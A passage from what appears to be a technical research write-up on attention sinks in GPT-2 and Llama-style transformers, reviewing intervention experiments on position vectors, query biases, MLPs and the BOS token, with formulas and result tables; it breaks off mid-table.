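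Their histograms combine positions 2 to 40, so they are less useful for comparing those positions with one another. A preference for position 2 over position 20 might not show up in them, though it would have to be small compared with the gap between position 1 and the rest.

There is a different sense in which causal transformers do favour early tokens gradually. Over several layers, information from an early token can reach a later one by more routes, because more of the tokens in between can attend to it. Suppose that every token divides its attention evenly among the positions available to it, and ignore the residual connections. After two layers, the weight of token j in the output at position n is

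```
influence of j on n = (1/n) Σ_{m=j}^{n} 1/m
```

At position 30, this gives 13% for the first token, 10% for the second, 4% for the tenth and 0.1% for the thirtieth. No head prefers any position here, so the causal mask alone causes the decline. These percentages describe the total flow of information through the network, whereas the attention sink is a pattern in the weights within individual heads.

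A preference for several early positions can also occur temporarily during training. *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks the attention patterns of a 30-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The sink at the first position appears earlier in training in the deep layers than in the shallow ones. In the shallow layers, it covers several early positions for a time and then narrows to the first, which a mechanism in the first two layers detects. No comparable record exists for GPT-2 small, so it is not known whether its sink went through such a phase.

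## How to trace the mechanism in a trained model, and what the interventions showed

The alignments measured so far show how GPT-2's weights could produce the attention sink, but not that the sink depends on those alignments. To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time and measured how much attention the first position still received. With small adjustments, the same analysis works on any transformer that adds learned position vectors at its input, such as Meta's OPT models.

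### A procedure for other models

1. Confirm that the model has a sink. Run a few hundred texts with different first words and record the attention weight on position 1 for each head and layer. A token at position i that spread its attention evenly would give position 1 a weight of 1/i. Averaged over the second half of an n-token text, this is about 1.39/n.

2. Inspect the position vectors. Compute the length and variance of every p_i and the cosine similarity between neighbours. If p_1 is almost identical to p_2, the position table cannot be what singles out the first position, and the model must use something else.

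3. Compute EPE_i for every position and subtract the average over all positions, which removes the constant MLP(0).

4. Test the estimate against the full first layer. Let L(x) be that layer's output for a one-token input x. For many different tokens e, compute

```
S(e) = L(e + p_1) - L(e + p_2)
```

and compare it with EPE_1 − EPE_2. One token is enough because position 1 attends only to itself. Report the ratio of the lengths and the cosine similarity, with and without the largest coordinates. A similar test on GPT-2 small gave a cosine of 0.76. If the value is much lower, use the average of S(e) instead of the EPE difference.

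5. Find the outlier coordinates of EPE_1. The threshold of three standard deviations used for GPT-2 is too lenient on its own, since about seven of 768 normally distributed random numbers would pass it. GPT-2's three outliers exceed 15, so look for a clear gap of that kind. Then record these coordinates at position 1 after every block to see where they grow.

6. Measure the score shift Δ in each later head, using the vectors after LayerNorm, and compare it with the whole gap in attention scores:

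```
bias part = Δ_1 - mean of Δ_j over j > 1
whole gap = mean over i of [ s_i1 - mean of s_ij over 1 < j ≤ i ]
```

The first number divided by the second estimates the fraction of the gap that comes from the query bias. The cosine similarity between b_Q and (EPE_1 − EPE_j)W_K shows whether the position signal is responsible.

7. Intervene. Replace p_1, alter the first MLP's output at position 1, remove the query bias, and zero the rows of W_K that belong to the outlier coordinates. Pair each change with a control that alters something else by a similar amount. Record attention to the other positions and the model's prediction error as well.

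Ran-Milo and colleagues have published their code and data, so one can check an implementation on GPT-2 small before moving to another model.

### Averaging over many texts

Instead of estimating the position signal from the weights, one can measure it in the residual stream. Song and Zhong, in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do this by averaging. Let h_ct be the residual vector at position t of text c after some layer. With C texts of T tokens each,

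```
μ     = average of h_ct over all texts and positions
pos_t = (average of h_ct over texts)     - μ
ctx_c = (average of h_ct over positions) - μ

h_ct = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_ct
```

Here pos_t is what the vectors at position t have in common across texts, ctx_c is what the vectors in one text have in common across positions, and resid_ct is the remainder. Averaging over texts removes most of the effect of particular words. If a coordinate has standard deviation s across texts, the random error in its average over C texts is s/√C. For GPT-2, Song and Zhong used about 6,400 texts of 512 tokens, so the error is about s/80.

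Averaging is better than EPE when the first layer's attention and LayerNorm matter, because the averages include their effects. Averaging also needs no position table and works at any depth, whereas EPE stops after the first MLP. Averages taken at successive layers would show, for example, in which layer coordinate 447 becomes massive. A quicker version is to feed the model a single token repeated to full length, so that only the position varies.

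EPE is better than averaging for attributing a signal to p_1 itself. An average contains everything that usually occurs at position 1, including the effect of having no earlier tokens to attend to. If every text starts with the same special token, the average contains that token too. One can combine the two methods by averaging the vectors at position 1 twice, once with p_1 and once with p_2 in its place. The difference between the two averages is the effect of p_1 at that layer. In GPT-2, one can compute this difference without any texts, from one-token inputs weighted by how often each token comes first.

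Song and Zhong left the first token out of their measurements because it attracts so much attention that it distorts their plots. The averages have to include it to describe a sink, but μ should be calculated without it, because its massive activations would affect every other position when μ is subtracted. If coordinate 447 is 3,000 at position 1 and near zero elsewhere, including the first token makes μ about 5.9 at that coordinate for texts of 512 tokens. Subtracting μ then gives all the other positions a value of about −5.9 there, although their actual values are near zero.

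μ also matters when the averages are used to split attention scores. Song and Zhong divide each score into four parts, according to whether the query and the key contribute position or content. They set μ to zero for convenience and report that it has little effect on how they interpret individual heads. For a sink it could matter a lot, because μW_Q acts as an additional query bias. Song and Zhong did add μ back in one test, of whether the position part of the score is highest at the attending token itself, because it made this pattern clearer.

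In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the method to models without EPE. They continued training the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama in several versions, including one with no position encoding and one with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. They averaged over 32,000 texts and then removed each position's average from the queries and keys. Attention scores toward the first few tokens fell sharply in both of these versions.

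This result shows that the model depends on something constant at the first positions, but not that this constant encodes position. In a model with massive activations, the vector at position 1 is nearly the same in every text, so its average is almost the whole vector, and removing the average is much like deleting the token. Another of their tests supports this reading. In the RoPE version, removing the position averages of the first four tokens inside attention raised perplexity from 6.06 to 12.28, and deleting those tokens' value vectors raised it to 11.98. Removing only the content part raised it to 6.63.

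### The ten conditions

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested ten conditions on the same 300 texts of 40 tokens as the baseline. For each condition, they measured the average attention weight that tokens 21 to 40 give to position 1 in layers 4 to 11, which was 0.563 in the baseline. The ± values are two standard errors.

| Condition | Change to the model | Attention to position 1 | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
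| Baseline | none | 0.563 ± 0.004 | 100.0% |
| No query bias | b_Q set to zero in every layer | 0.251 ± 0.003 | 44.7% |
| p_1 replaced | p_2 used at position 1 | 0.017 ± 0.001 | 3.0% |
| EPE swap | EPE directions of positions 1 and 2 exchanged in the first MLP's output | 0.035 ± 0.002 | 6.2% |
| Raw-embedding swap | the same exchange with the directions of p_1 and p_2 | 0.557 ± 0.006 | 99.0% |
| First token erased | e_1 set to zero, p_1 kept | 0.561 ± 0.004 | 99.7% |
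| No MLP | all 12 MLPs skipped | 0.283 ± 0.009 | 50.3% |
| No position embeddings | every p_i removed | 0.099 ± 0.015 | 17.5% |
| Top three key coordinates zeroed | rows 138, 378 and 447 of W_K set to zero | 0.367 ± 0.004 | 65.2% |
| Random key coordinates zeroed | three random rows of W_K set to zero | 0.563 ± 0.004 | 100.0% |

The percentages in the last column treat zero attention as the absence of a sink. A more natural reference is an even split, which would give position 1 a weight of about 0.034 on this metric. The log-odds are also a better scale than the weight itself:

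```
log-odds(w) = ln( w / (1 - w) )
```

If the score toward position 1 rises by some amount after the division by 8, and the other scores stay the same, the log-odds rise by exactly that amount. On this scale, the conditions that weaken the sink compare as follows:

| Condition | Weight relative to an even split | Change in log-odds from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Top three key coordinates zeroed | 10.8 times | −0.80 |
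| No MLP | 8.3 times | −1.18 |
| No query bias | 7.4 times | −1.35 |
| No position embeddings | 2.9 times | −2.46 |
| EPE swap | 1.0 times | −3.57 |
| p_1 replaced | 0.5 times | −4.31 |

An even split would be a change of −3.60. These figures are rough because the weights are averages over heads. With an average of 0.251, the sink may have weakened somewhat in most heads, or it may have disappeared completely in some and remained in others. Results for each head would distinguish these cases.

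### Removing the position vectors

Only replacing p_1 with p_2 or swapping the EPE directions removes the sink. Removing all the position embeddings leaves almost six times as much attention on the first token as replacing p_1 does, even though it is a more drastic change.

The likely reason is that GPT-2 was never trained on inputs without position vectors. Removing them changes all 40 input vectors and the balance between token and position that LayerNorm passes to the first block. Replacing p_1 with p_2 leaves the other 39 input vectors unchanged, so it is the better test of what p_1 does. The 0.099 is more a measure of how GPT-2 behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

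The sink that remains without position embeddings also varies widely between inputs. If the standard error was computed over the 300 inputs, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with about 0.035 at baseline. Weights cannot be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean of 0.099 implies that some inputs keep a much stronger sink than average. Perhaps certain first tokens attract attention even without p_1. Sorting the results by first token, or by whether the text is prose, mathematics or code, would test this.

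The replacement has a smaller flaw, because it uses p_2 twice and omits p_1, which also never happened in training. A cleaner version would shift every position embedding, so that a 40-token text receives p_101 to p_140. Each embedding would then have its usual neighbours, and if the sink still disappeared, the duplicate p_2 could not be the cause.

Neither version shows that p_1 is sufficient to create a sink. To test this, one could put p_1 on the twentieth token, give the first token a different position vector, and measure attention to both. If later tokens now attend mainly to the twentieth, p_1 can create a sink wherever it occurs. If they don't, the mechanism also needs some property unique to the first position, such as having no earlier tokens to mix with.

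### The query bias and the key coordinates

Setting b_Q to zero lowers the log-odds by about 1.35, or about 11 points of attention score before the division by 8. By this rough measure, the query bias accounts for a little over a third of the baseline gap of about 29 points. A strong sink remains without the bias.

This intervention isolates the cause better than most. Position 1 always attends only to itself, with a weight of 1, so changing the queries or keys can't alter its residual vector in any layer. The large coordinates therefore reach the later heads unchanged, and the weaker sink must come from how the other tokens' attention depends on them.

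The remaining sink could come from b_LN W_Q and m W_Q, the other two constants in every query. Subtracting them one after the other would show whether the sink falls to an even split. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that factors they didn't identify must contribute.

Zeroing the rows of W_K for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 has a smaller effect, and the sink keeps 65% of its attention. This doesn't fit easily with the result for the query bias. If b_Q strengthened the sink only by raising the score at these three coordinates of position 1, zeroing their rows would remove the whole effect of the bias. It would also remove the rest of the query's contribution through them, which should be positive because nearly all queries in the later layers favour coordinate 447. The drop should therefore be at least as large as the 1.35 from removing b_Q, but it is only 0.80.

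One explanation is that much of the gap comes from low scores at the other positions. LayerNorm shrinks everything at position 1 except the large coordinates. Once the rows for those coordinates are zero, the key at position 1 is close to a constant that all keys share, so its score relative to that constant is close to zero. Position 1 still has the highest score if the others are negative. The measured drop of 0.80 is about 6 points before the division by 8. This would fit a head where position 1 scores 6 and the others score −23, since zeroing the rows would reduce the gap from 29 to 23. Removing b_Q could have a larger effect because the bias also lowers the scores at the other positions.

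Averaging the actual scores at position 1 and elsewhere, with the shared constant removed, would test this without any intervention. Combining the two interventions would help too:

| Query bias | Three rows of W_K | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.563 |
| removed | kept | 0.251 |
| kept | zeroed | 0.367 |
| removed | zeroed | not measured |

If attention in the last row were well below 0.367, the query bias would have an effect outside the three coordinates. If it were well below 0.251, other parts of the query would be using those coordinates.

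The control with three random rows is weak. After LayerNorm, an ordinary coordinate at position 1 is tiny, so zeroing almost any three ordinary rows would hardly change the key there. A harder control would zero rows that contribute as much to the keys at other positions as the chosen three contribute at position 1. If that left the sink intact, the three coordinates would matter for more than their size.

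### What the swap exchanges

The EPE swap is the main evidence that the sink depends on the first MLP's output. Let m_j be that output at position j, and let u_j be the vector whose direction is to be exchanged, which is EPE_j for the EPE swap and p_j for the raw-embedding swap. Ran-Milo and colleagues compute

```
û_j = u_j / |u_j|
α   = m_1 · û_1

m_1 ← m_1 - α û_1 + α û_2
m_2 ← m_2 + α û_1 - α û_2
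```

The number α is the size of m_1's component along the first direction. The formula removes this component from position 1 and adds one of equal size along the second direction, then does the reverse at position 2.

Attention to position 1 falls to 0.035 under the EPE swap but stays at 0.557 under the raw-embedding swap. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that later layers rely on the signal as the MLP has processed it and not on the raw embedding. However, the two swaps may differ greatly in size. Each moves m_1 by a distance of

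```
α × sqrt( 2 (1 - û_1 · û_2) )
```

Suppose m_1 has a length of 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with EPE_1 but only 0.05 with p_1. If û_1 and û_2 are perpendicular in both cases, the EPE swap moves m_1 by 127 and the raw-embedding swap moves it by 7. The raw-embedding swap would then leave the sink intact because it barely changes m_1.

Other measurements of GPT-2 suggest that this may be the case. Song and Zhong ran the model on random tokens and found that the average length of the residual vectors grows by a factor of 10.92 in the first layer, while the output is nearly perpendicular to the input. If it were exactly perpendicular, the vector the layer adds would have a cosine similarity of −0.09 with the input. These measurements combine token and position and are averaged over all positions, so the value for p_1 could differ. Reporting α and the distance for both swaps would settle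 this. A fairer control would move m_1 along the raw-embedding directions by the same distance as the EPE swap does.

The raw-embedding swap also leaves p_1 in the residual stream at position 1, because it changes only the MLP's output. The EPE swap leaves p_1 there too, yet the sink disappeared, so the raw embedding alone is not enough to sustain the sink in an otherwise working model.

There is a problem with the EPE swap at position 2. Its own component along û_2 is probably much smaller than α, because EPE_1 is so much larger than an ordinary EPE. If α is 100 and position 2 has a component of 5, subtracting 100 leaves −95. Position 1, meanwhile, receives about 20 times as much of the EPE_2 direction as position 2 normally has. Neither vector occurs in ordinary text. Exchanging each position's own amount would avoid this:

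```
β = m_2 · û_2

m_1 ← m_1 - α û_1 + β û_2
m_2 ← m_2 + α û_1 - β û_2
```

Ran-Milo and colleagues also describe the swap as moving the sink to another position. Their metric counts only attention to position 1, so the 0.035 shows that the sink left position 1 but not whether it moved to the other swapped position. They report similar results when they swap position 1 with positions other than 2. Measuring attention to the position swapped with position 1 in each case would show whether the sink follows the EPE direction.

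### Isolating the first MLP

Skipping all 12 MLPs leaves a weight of 0.283, which Ran-Milo and colleagues consider consistent with the first MLP's role. They disabled every MLP because later ones process the position vectors similarly, though more weakly. But this makes it impossible to tell how much of the effect comes from the first MLP. A later MLP could matter more, since one supplies most of the growth of coordinate 447 in the trace in *the curious case of the bos token* (Dial, 2025). Skipping all the MLPs also changes every query in the later layers.

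With all the MLPs off, there is no EPE, yet the first token surprisingly still receives more than eight times an even share of attention. The raw p_1 might attract attention when nothing else writes large values to the residual stream. Replacing p_1 with p_2 while the MLPs are off would test this.

Skipping one MLP at a time would be a better test, and skipping it only at position 1 would be better still, because the other tokens' queries would then change only through their attention to position 1. An even gentler method is to borrow the MLP's output from another run. First run the text normally and store the first MLP's output at position 1. Then run it again with p_2 in place of p_1 and store the output there. Inserting each stored output into the other run gives four combinations:

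| Position vector at position 1 | First MLP's output taken from | Sink if only the MLP's output matters |
|---|---|---|
| p_1 | run with p_1 | yes (0.563 measured) |
| p_1 | run with p_2 | no |
| p_2 | run with p_1 | yes |
| p_2 | run with p_2 | no (0.017 measured) |

The two mixed combinations separate the effect of the first MLP's output from that of the rest of the stream, which includes the first attention block's output. If neither combination had a full sink, a later block would presumably need both the MLP's output and the rest of the stream to produce one. Repeating the test with the third layer's MLP would show whether the growth of coordinate 447 contributes to the sink or only accompanies it.

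### Edits that take the model outside its training

Several of the ten conditions produce internal states that did not occur in GPT-2's training, because it was never trained without MLPs or position vectors, or with a first token whose embedding was zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal vectors away from their natural distribution. In constructed examples, such vectors activated pathways that normally do nothing, yet the network's behaviour still seemed to confirm the hypothesis being tested.

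Swapping a single direction carries a specific version of this risk. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing one subspace had the expected effect, but through a parallel pathway that was otherwise dormant. In GPT-2, a large component along EPE_2 at position 1 might likewise activate something that suppresses the sink but is inactive in normal text. This is less likely because replacing p_1 also removes the sink, without creating an oversized component. But that replacement doesn't show which block is responsible, which is what the swap was meant to determine.

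*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* also describes two ways to limit the damage. Causal scrubbing inserts values that the model produced on other inputs, as the four-way test above does. Optimal ablation uses the replacement that distorts the model least. The natural substitute for the erased first token is a different token. Reducing the query bias and the rows of W_K in small steps would show whether the sink weakens steadily or collapses at some point. Dial's test of coordinate 447 made a similarly small change, moving the value by only 0.1 after LayerNorm.

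After any intervention, it helps to compare the length and direction of the altered residual vectors with those of natural ones, and to record the prediction error. If the sink vanishes while the model still predicts text reasonably well, the edit has probably affected something specific. If the error rises enormously, the sink may have disappeared along with most of the model's other behaviour. Ran-Milo and colleagues report only attention weights, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

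### Attention is not the same as influence

The prediction error also matters because attention to the first token can be high while its effect on the output is small, since its value vector is short. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured influence more directly in four models, including GPT-2. They moved a ten-word window along a text, so that every word appeared once at each of the ten positions. Then they used layer conductance, which estimates how much each position's vector at a given layer contributes to the prediction as the input changes from zero embeddings to the actual text.

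The preference for early positions was slight and strongest in the early layers. Even in GPT-Neo and Llama-3, where it was most visible, the share of the first two positions peaked at just over 25% of the total influence, compared with 20% for an even split. The share of the last two words rose steadily with depth. In the last layer, almost all the influence came from the final word, which is unavoidable because the model predicts the next word from that position's vector alone.

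GPT-2's sink in layers 4 to 11 therefore has no obvious counterpart in these profiles. The sink may have little influence on predictions, or conductance may fail to detect its influence. Conductance measures the effect of changing the embeddings from zero to their real values, and the vector at position 1 hardly depends on the first token's embedding. If the zero baseline kept the position vectors, the vector at position 1 would barely change, and conductance would miss its contribution even if the model relied on it as a constant.

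Replacing the first token's value vectors in layers 4 to 11 would answer this directly, because it leaves every attention weight in the edited layer unchanged. One version would set the vectors to zero, and another would set them to their average over many texts. If prediction error rose a lot with zeros but not with averages, that would mean GPT-2 uses the sink as a fixed bias. If the error hardly rose in either case, the heads would be attending to the first token mainly to avoid adding anything.

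## Attention sinks in transformers that lack one of the parts

GPT-2's attention sink depends on its query biases, first position vector and MLPs, since changing any of them in the trained model weakens the sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that none of these parts is necessary for a sink, because other transformers lack one of them and still have one. They conclude that different architectures produce the sink through different circuits, so an edit that removes it from one model may fail on another. They also suggest that the sink meets a structural need, and that training builds it from whatever parts the architecture provides.

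One good counterexample shows that a part is unnecessary in general. The claim that transformers structurally need a sink is much stronger, because it implies that a transformer could not work equally well without one.

### The evidence for each part

The evidence that sinks can form without a part is strongest for the query bias. Llama models have none, yet Gu and colleagues found a sink in 92% of the heads in Llama-2-7B and 99% of those in Llama-3-8B. These models also use RMSNorm, which has no bias term, so they have only one of the three constants in GPT-2's queries, m W_Q, which comes from what the residual vectors have in common.

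To test the role of position embeddings, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models that differed only in how they encode position. Each had about 60 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, and was trained on 5 billion tokens. The threshold for a sink is again an average attention weight of 0.3 on the first token.

| Position encoding | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
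| None | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Fixed sine and cosine vectors | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Learned position vectors | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| Learned bias for relative distance | 35.53% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.18% | 3.73 |

The model with no position encoding also has no query biases, so it lacks two of GPT-2's parts, yet a fifth of its heads have a sink. The model with learned position vectors is the closest to a GPT-2 trained without query biases, and a third of its heads have a sink. Position vectors at the input may make a sink easier to learn, since both models that have them show more sinks than the models with ALiBi, RoPE or no encoding, but the evidence is weak because there is only one model per method.

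The evidence that sinks form in transformers without MLP blocks is much weaker. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite only one paper, by Hong and Lee in 2025, and give no figures from it. It is about attention entropy collapse, a training problem in which a head's attention concentrates on very few tokens. Those could be any tokens, so the paper supports the argument only if the attention consistently falls on the first one. A first-token sink without MLPs is plausible, because a model with a position table could learn a large enough p_1 directly, without an MLP to amplify it.

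The third component of GPT-2's circuit, the structure of the key matrix, has no counterexample at all. None of the architectures that Ran-Milo and colleagues mention does without keys, and a sink can't form unless the first key differs from the others in a way that queries favour. This follows from the average score gap between position 1 and another position j:

```
average over i of (q_i · k_1 - q_i · k_j) = q̄ · (k_1 - k_j)
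```

Here q̄ is the average query. If most tokens strongly favour position 1, this gap must be positive, so the queries must share a component that points along k_1 − k_j. With RoPE, the same holds for the rotated queries and keys. GPT-2 gets part of this component from the query bias b_Q, while a Llama model, which has no query bias, has to get it from the residual stream.

The trained GPT-2 can need a part to form a sink even if a model trained without that part would form one another way. For example, replacing p_1 in the trained network nearly removes the sink because the other weights developed with p_1 in place. This experiment doesn't test whether a model with a different architecture could learn to form a sink without p_1.

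### How the causal mask can mark the first position

A model without position vectors needs another way to distinguish the first token. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, propose that it uses the causal mask. They studied Llama-3.1-8B without its usual BOS token, so each text began with an ordinary token. In their account, the sink develops as follows:

1. In the first attention block, the first token can attend only to itself, so each head outputs that token's own value vector. Every later token receives a weighted average of several value vectors.
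2. Averaging cancels some of the differences between the value vectors, which makes the attention output shorter at later positions.
3. The first two MLPs respond to the unmixed output at position 1. They make the residual vector there much longer and turn it towards nearly the same direction in every text.
4. Normalisation removes the length but keeps the direction, so later heads receive an almost constant vector at position 1 and can give it a key that most queries favour.

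To estimate the effect of averaging, Peng and colleagues assume that all value vectors have length 1 and lie at the same angle to a common direction u. Each value vector is then

```
v_j = α u + sqrt(1 - α²) s_j
```

where α is its cosine similarity with u, and s_j is a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to u. If the attention weights are p_j, the output c = Σ p_j v_j has an expected squared length of

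```
E|c|² = α² + (1 - α²) E[ Σ_j p_j² ]
```

Averaging preserves the shared part α u and partly cancels the random parts. At position 1, the only attention weight is 1, so the sum of squared weights and the expected length are both 1. If a token at position n spreads its attention evenly, the sum is 1/n, and the length falls towards α as n grows.

The measured lengths fall in the same way. The last column of the table shows the values the formula gives for even attention, scaled to match the first row, with α set to 0.67 to match the last row.

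| Position | Measured length in Llama-3.1-8B | Length from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 17 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 65 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The formula's values fall too quickly at first, as expected if early tokens concentrate their attention instead of spreading it evenly. An attention split of roughly 88% to 12% at position 2 would give the measured 0.82.

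Length alone seems too weak a signal to identify the first position, though. The average length falls by only 6% from position 1 to position 2, and in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B it falls by 1%, from 1.04 to 1.03. Individual tokens could easily differ by more than that. Peng and colleagues add that the first token's attention output keeps a more consistent direction from text to text, but their formula implies the opposite. With α at 0.67, the output at position 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with u, while an even average over 65 tokens has a similarity of about 0.99. The constant direction at position 1 must therefore come from the MLPs, which must respond to something other than an already constant input.

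Another group's intervention, which Peng and colleagues cite, provides better evidence for the role of the mask. Preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens was enough to turn it into a sink. Raising the variance of its attention output had the same effect, but just making its vector longer did not. This supports the idea that the unmixed output triggers the sink, though it doesn't show which property the MLPs respond to.

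Peng and colleagues also located where the model separates the first position from the rest. In two-dimensional plots of the internal vectors, those from the first position form a separate cluster before the second layer's MLP. If one head's output is subtracted, they already cluster inside the first layer's MLP. The plots show that the first position can be distinguished at these points, but not that later blocks use this information.

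In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured the length of the vector at position 1 in Llama-3.2-3B, with BOS present. The length is 1.1 at the input, 19.9 after the first layer and 594 by the sixth. It stays near that value through most of the network and drops to 248 in the last layer. In the middle of the network, the vector is about 14 times as long as a typical vector at a later position.

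Peng and colleagues suggest that such a long vector helps to keep the sink stable during training. If an update changes the vector x by a small amount, only the part perpendicular to x changes its direction. After normalisation, the change is approximately

```
change in normalised x ≈ δx_⊥ / r(x)
```

where δx_⊥ is that perpendicular part and r(x) is the root mean square of the coordinates of x. A vector 14 times as long turns only a fourteenth as far for the same change. This would give training a reason to produce massive activations, if updates cause changes of similar absolute size in long and short vectors.

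GPT-2's first token is equally unmixed, but GPT-2 small seems to rely on its position table instead of that signal. Replacing p_1 with p_2 makes the sink nearly vanish, even though the causal mask is unchanged. One possible reason is that p_1 is very different from the other position vectors from the start, while the causal mask produces a subtler difference that the model would first have to learn to detect.

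### The BOS token and the first position

In a model that always starts with BOS, removing that token separates its effect from that of its position. Peng and colleagues did this with three Llama models and Mistral-7B, and published averages over all layers, over all but the first, and so on. From these averages one can work out the share of heads with a sink in individual layers:

| Model | BOS | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 onwards |
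|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | present | 37% | 99% | 95% |
| | removed | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | present | 64% | 100% | 92% |
| | removed | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | present | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| | removed | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | present | 62% | 99% | 88% |
| | removed | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The Llama models appear to have two mechanisms for producing a sink. The BOS embedding produces one immediately, while an ordinary first token becomes one only after two layers, which agrees with the proposed circuit. From the third layer on, the share of heads with a sink is almost the same with or without BOS. Mistral seems to have only the BOS mechanism. Removing BOS lowers the share of heads with a sink across all its layers from 87.45% to 1.87%.

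Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. They argue that Mistral was less likely to learn a positional sink because, in long texts, the first token falls outside the window of later tokens. However, when Gu and colleagues trained small models with sliding windows, the first token still became a sink for every token that could attend to it, unless the window was very small. They also found a sink in 75% of the heads of an earlier Mistral-7B when the input was randomly drawn tokens. If those sequences didn't begin with BOS, the two versions of Mistral behave very differently, and the window can't fully explain the difference.

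Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS instead of removing it. They placed it at position 9 and measured how much attention each position receives on average from the head that attends to it most:

| Model | BOS at position 9: attention to position 9 | BOS at position 9: attention to position 1 | Random uncommon token at position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.59 | below 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | not reported | below 0.40 |

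They conclude that the sink is tied to the BOS token and not to the first position. In Llama, however, position 1 still receives 0.59. In texts of 256 tokens, a head that gives 0.92 of its attention to position 9 can give position 1 at most about 0.11 on average. The two values must therefore come from different heads or layers, so Llama has a sink in both places. This would fit two mechanisms, one responding to the BOS embedding wherever it occurs and the other to the first position.

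The result with a random first token seems to contradict the result of removing BOS. Ruscio and colleagues found that no head in Llama-3.2-1B gave a random first token more than 0.05 of its attention, whereas Peng and colleagues found that 79% of heads had a sink without BOS. The choice of layer could explain the difference, because neither test would show a sink in layers 1 and 2. Ruscio and colleagues don't state which layer their values come from.

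A difference in layers doesn't explain every discrepancy. The reported maximum for Mistral with BOS in its usual place is only 0.27, although BOS removal shows that most heads in every part of that model normally exceed 0.3. Measuring both positions in every layer, with the same texts and threshold, would settle the matter.

The training data partly determine which mechanism a model learns, and the sink can depend on either a reliable token or a reliable position. When Gu and colleagues placed one fixed token at the second or third position of every training sequence, the sink formed on that token instead of the first. When they replaced the first token of every sequence with a random one, the sink stayed at position 1 and appeared in 27% of heads, up from 18%. When they made the first two tokens random, it moved to position 2, appearing there in 14% of heads and at position 1 in 2%.

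A fixed first token also makes the sink develop sooner. Peng and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters with and without BOS. After 20 billion tokens, 36% of heads had a sink in the model with BOS and 10% in the one without. After 100 billion tokens, the figures were 77% and 80%. The researchers suggest that an ordinary first token slows the sink's development because the model also has to use the vector at position 1 to predict the second token, a prediction that depends on which token came first.

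### A text made of one repeated token

When a text repeats a single token, the sink survives in GPT2-XL but disappears in Llama and Mistral. Llama and Mistral have no position vectors, so all tokens in such a text enter the first layer with the same vector x. They have the same value vector v, so the attention output at every position is

```
Σ_j α_ij v = v Σ_j α_ij = v
```

The attention weights make no difference, because an average of identical vectors is that same vector. The first MLP therefore receives the same vector at every position, so the vectors are still identical after the first layer and, by the same argument, after every later layer. If the vector at position 1 develops massive activations, so do the vectors at all other positions, and no position stands out as a sink.

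This result agrees with the proposed role of the causal mask. Mixing identical vectors leaves them unchanged, so every repeated token looks like an unmixed first token. Because repetition removes differences in both content and mixing, the test cannot show which of the two distinguishes the first token in a Llama model.

The attention weights can still vary with distance. With no position encoding at all, every score is equal, and a token at position t gives exactly 1/t of its attention to each position. With ALiBi, the nearest position gets the most. For RoPE, Gu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the weight that any position can receive:

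```
α_tj ≤ exp(2ξ) / ( exp(2ξ) + t - 1 )
```

where ξ is the product of the query's and the key's lengths, including the scaling before the softmax. This limit falls to zero in long texts, but it can be weak in short ones. If ξ is 2, it is 46% at position 64 and 5% at position 1,000. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a sink in the 64-token inputs that Gu and colleagues used, but they measured none in Llama or Mistral.

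When the input to GPT-2 is one token repeated, the vectors entering the first layer are x + p_1, x + p_2 and so on, where x is the token's embedding and p_i is the embedding of position i. These vectors already differ from one another, so the attention sink can persist.

Repeated tokens also make it possible to isolate the effect of p_1. Gu and colleagues used them in two experiments on GPT2-XL, replacing p_1 with a later position vector p_t in one and swapping the two vectors in the other.

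| Position t | p_1 replaced: heads with a sink at position 1 | Exchanged: heads with a sink at position 1 | Exchanged: heads with a sink at position t |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 62.28% | 62.28% | – |
| 5 | 0.20% | 1.44% | 57.63% |
| 10 | 2.36% | 3.73% | 54.48% |
| 20 | 10.63% | 8.95% | 51.70% |

After the exchange, the sink moves with p_1 to its new position, which the single measurement at position 1 in GPT-2 small could not show. GPT2-XL's sink therefore does not require a position with no earlier tokens. The token at position 20 can attend to 19 earlier ones, and p_1 still makes it a sink in more than half of the heads.

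The conclusion applies most directly to repeated tokens, where the token at position 20 mixes in vectors that differ only in their position vectors. In ordinary text, mixing also adds the content of other tokens, which could interfere with the signal from p_1. Repeating the exchange on ordinary text in GPT-2 small would test this and allow direct comparison with the other interventions on that model.

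### Changing the architecture before training

If heads use the first token mainly as a place for unneeded attention, they should stop when the model offers a better one. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding learned vectors to the attention heads of their small models:

| Addition to each head | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
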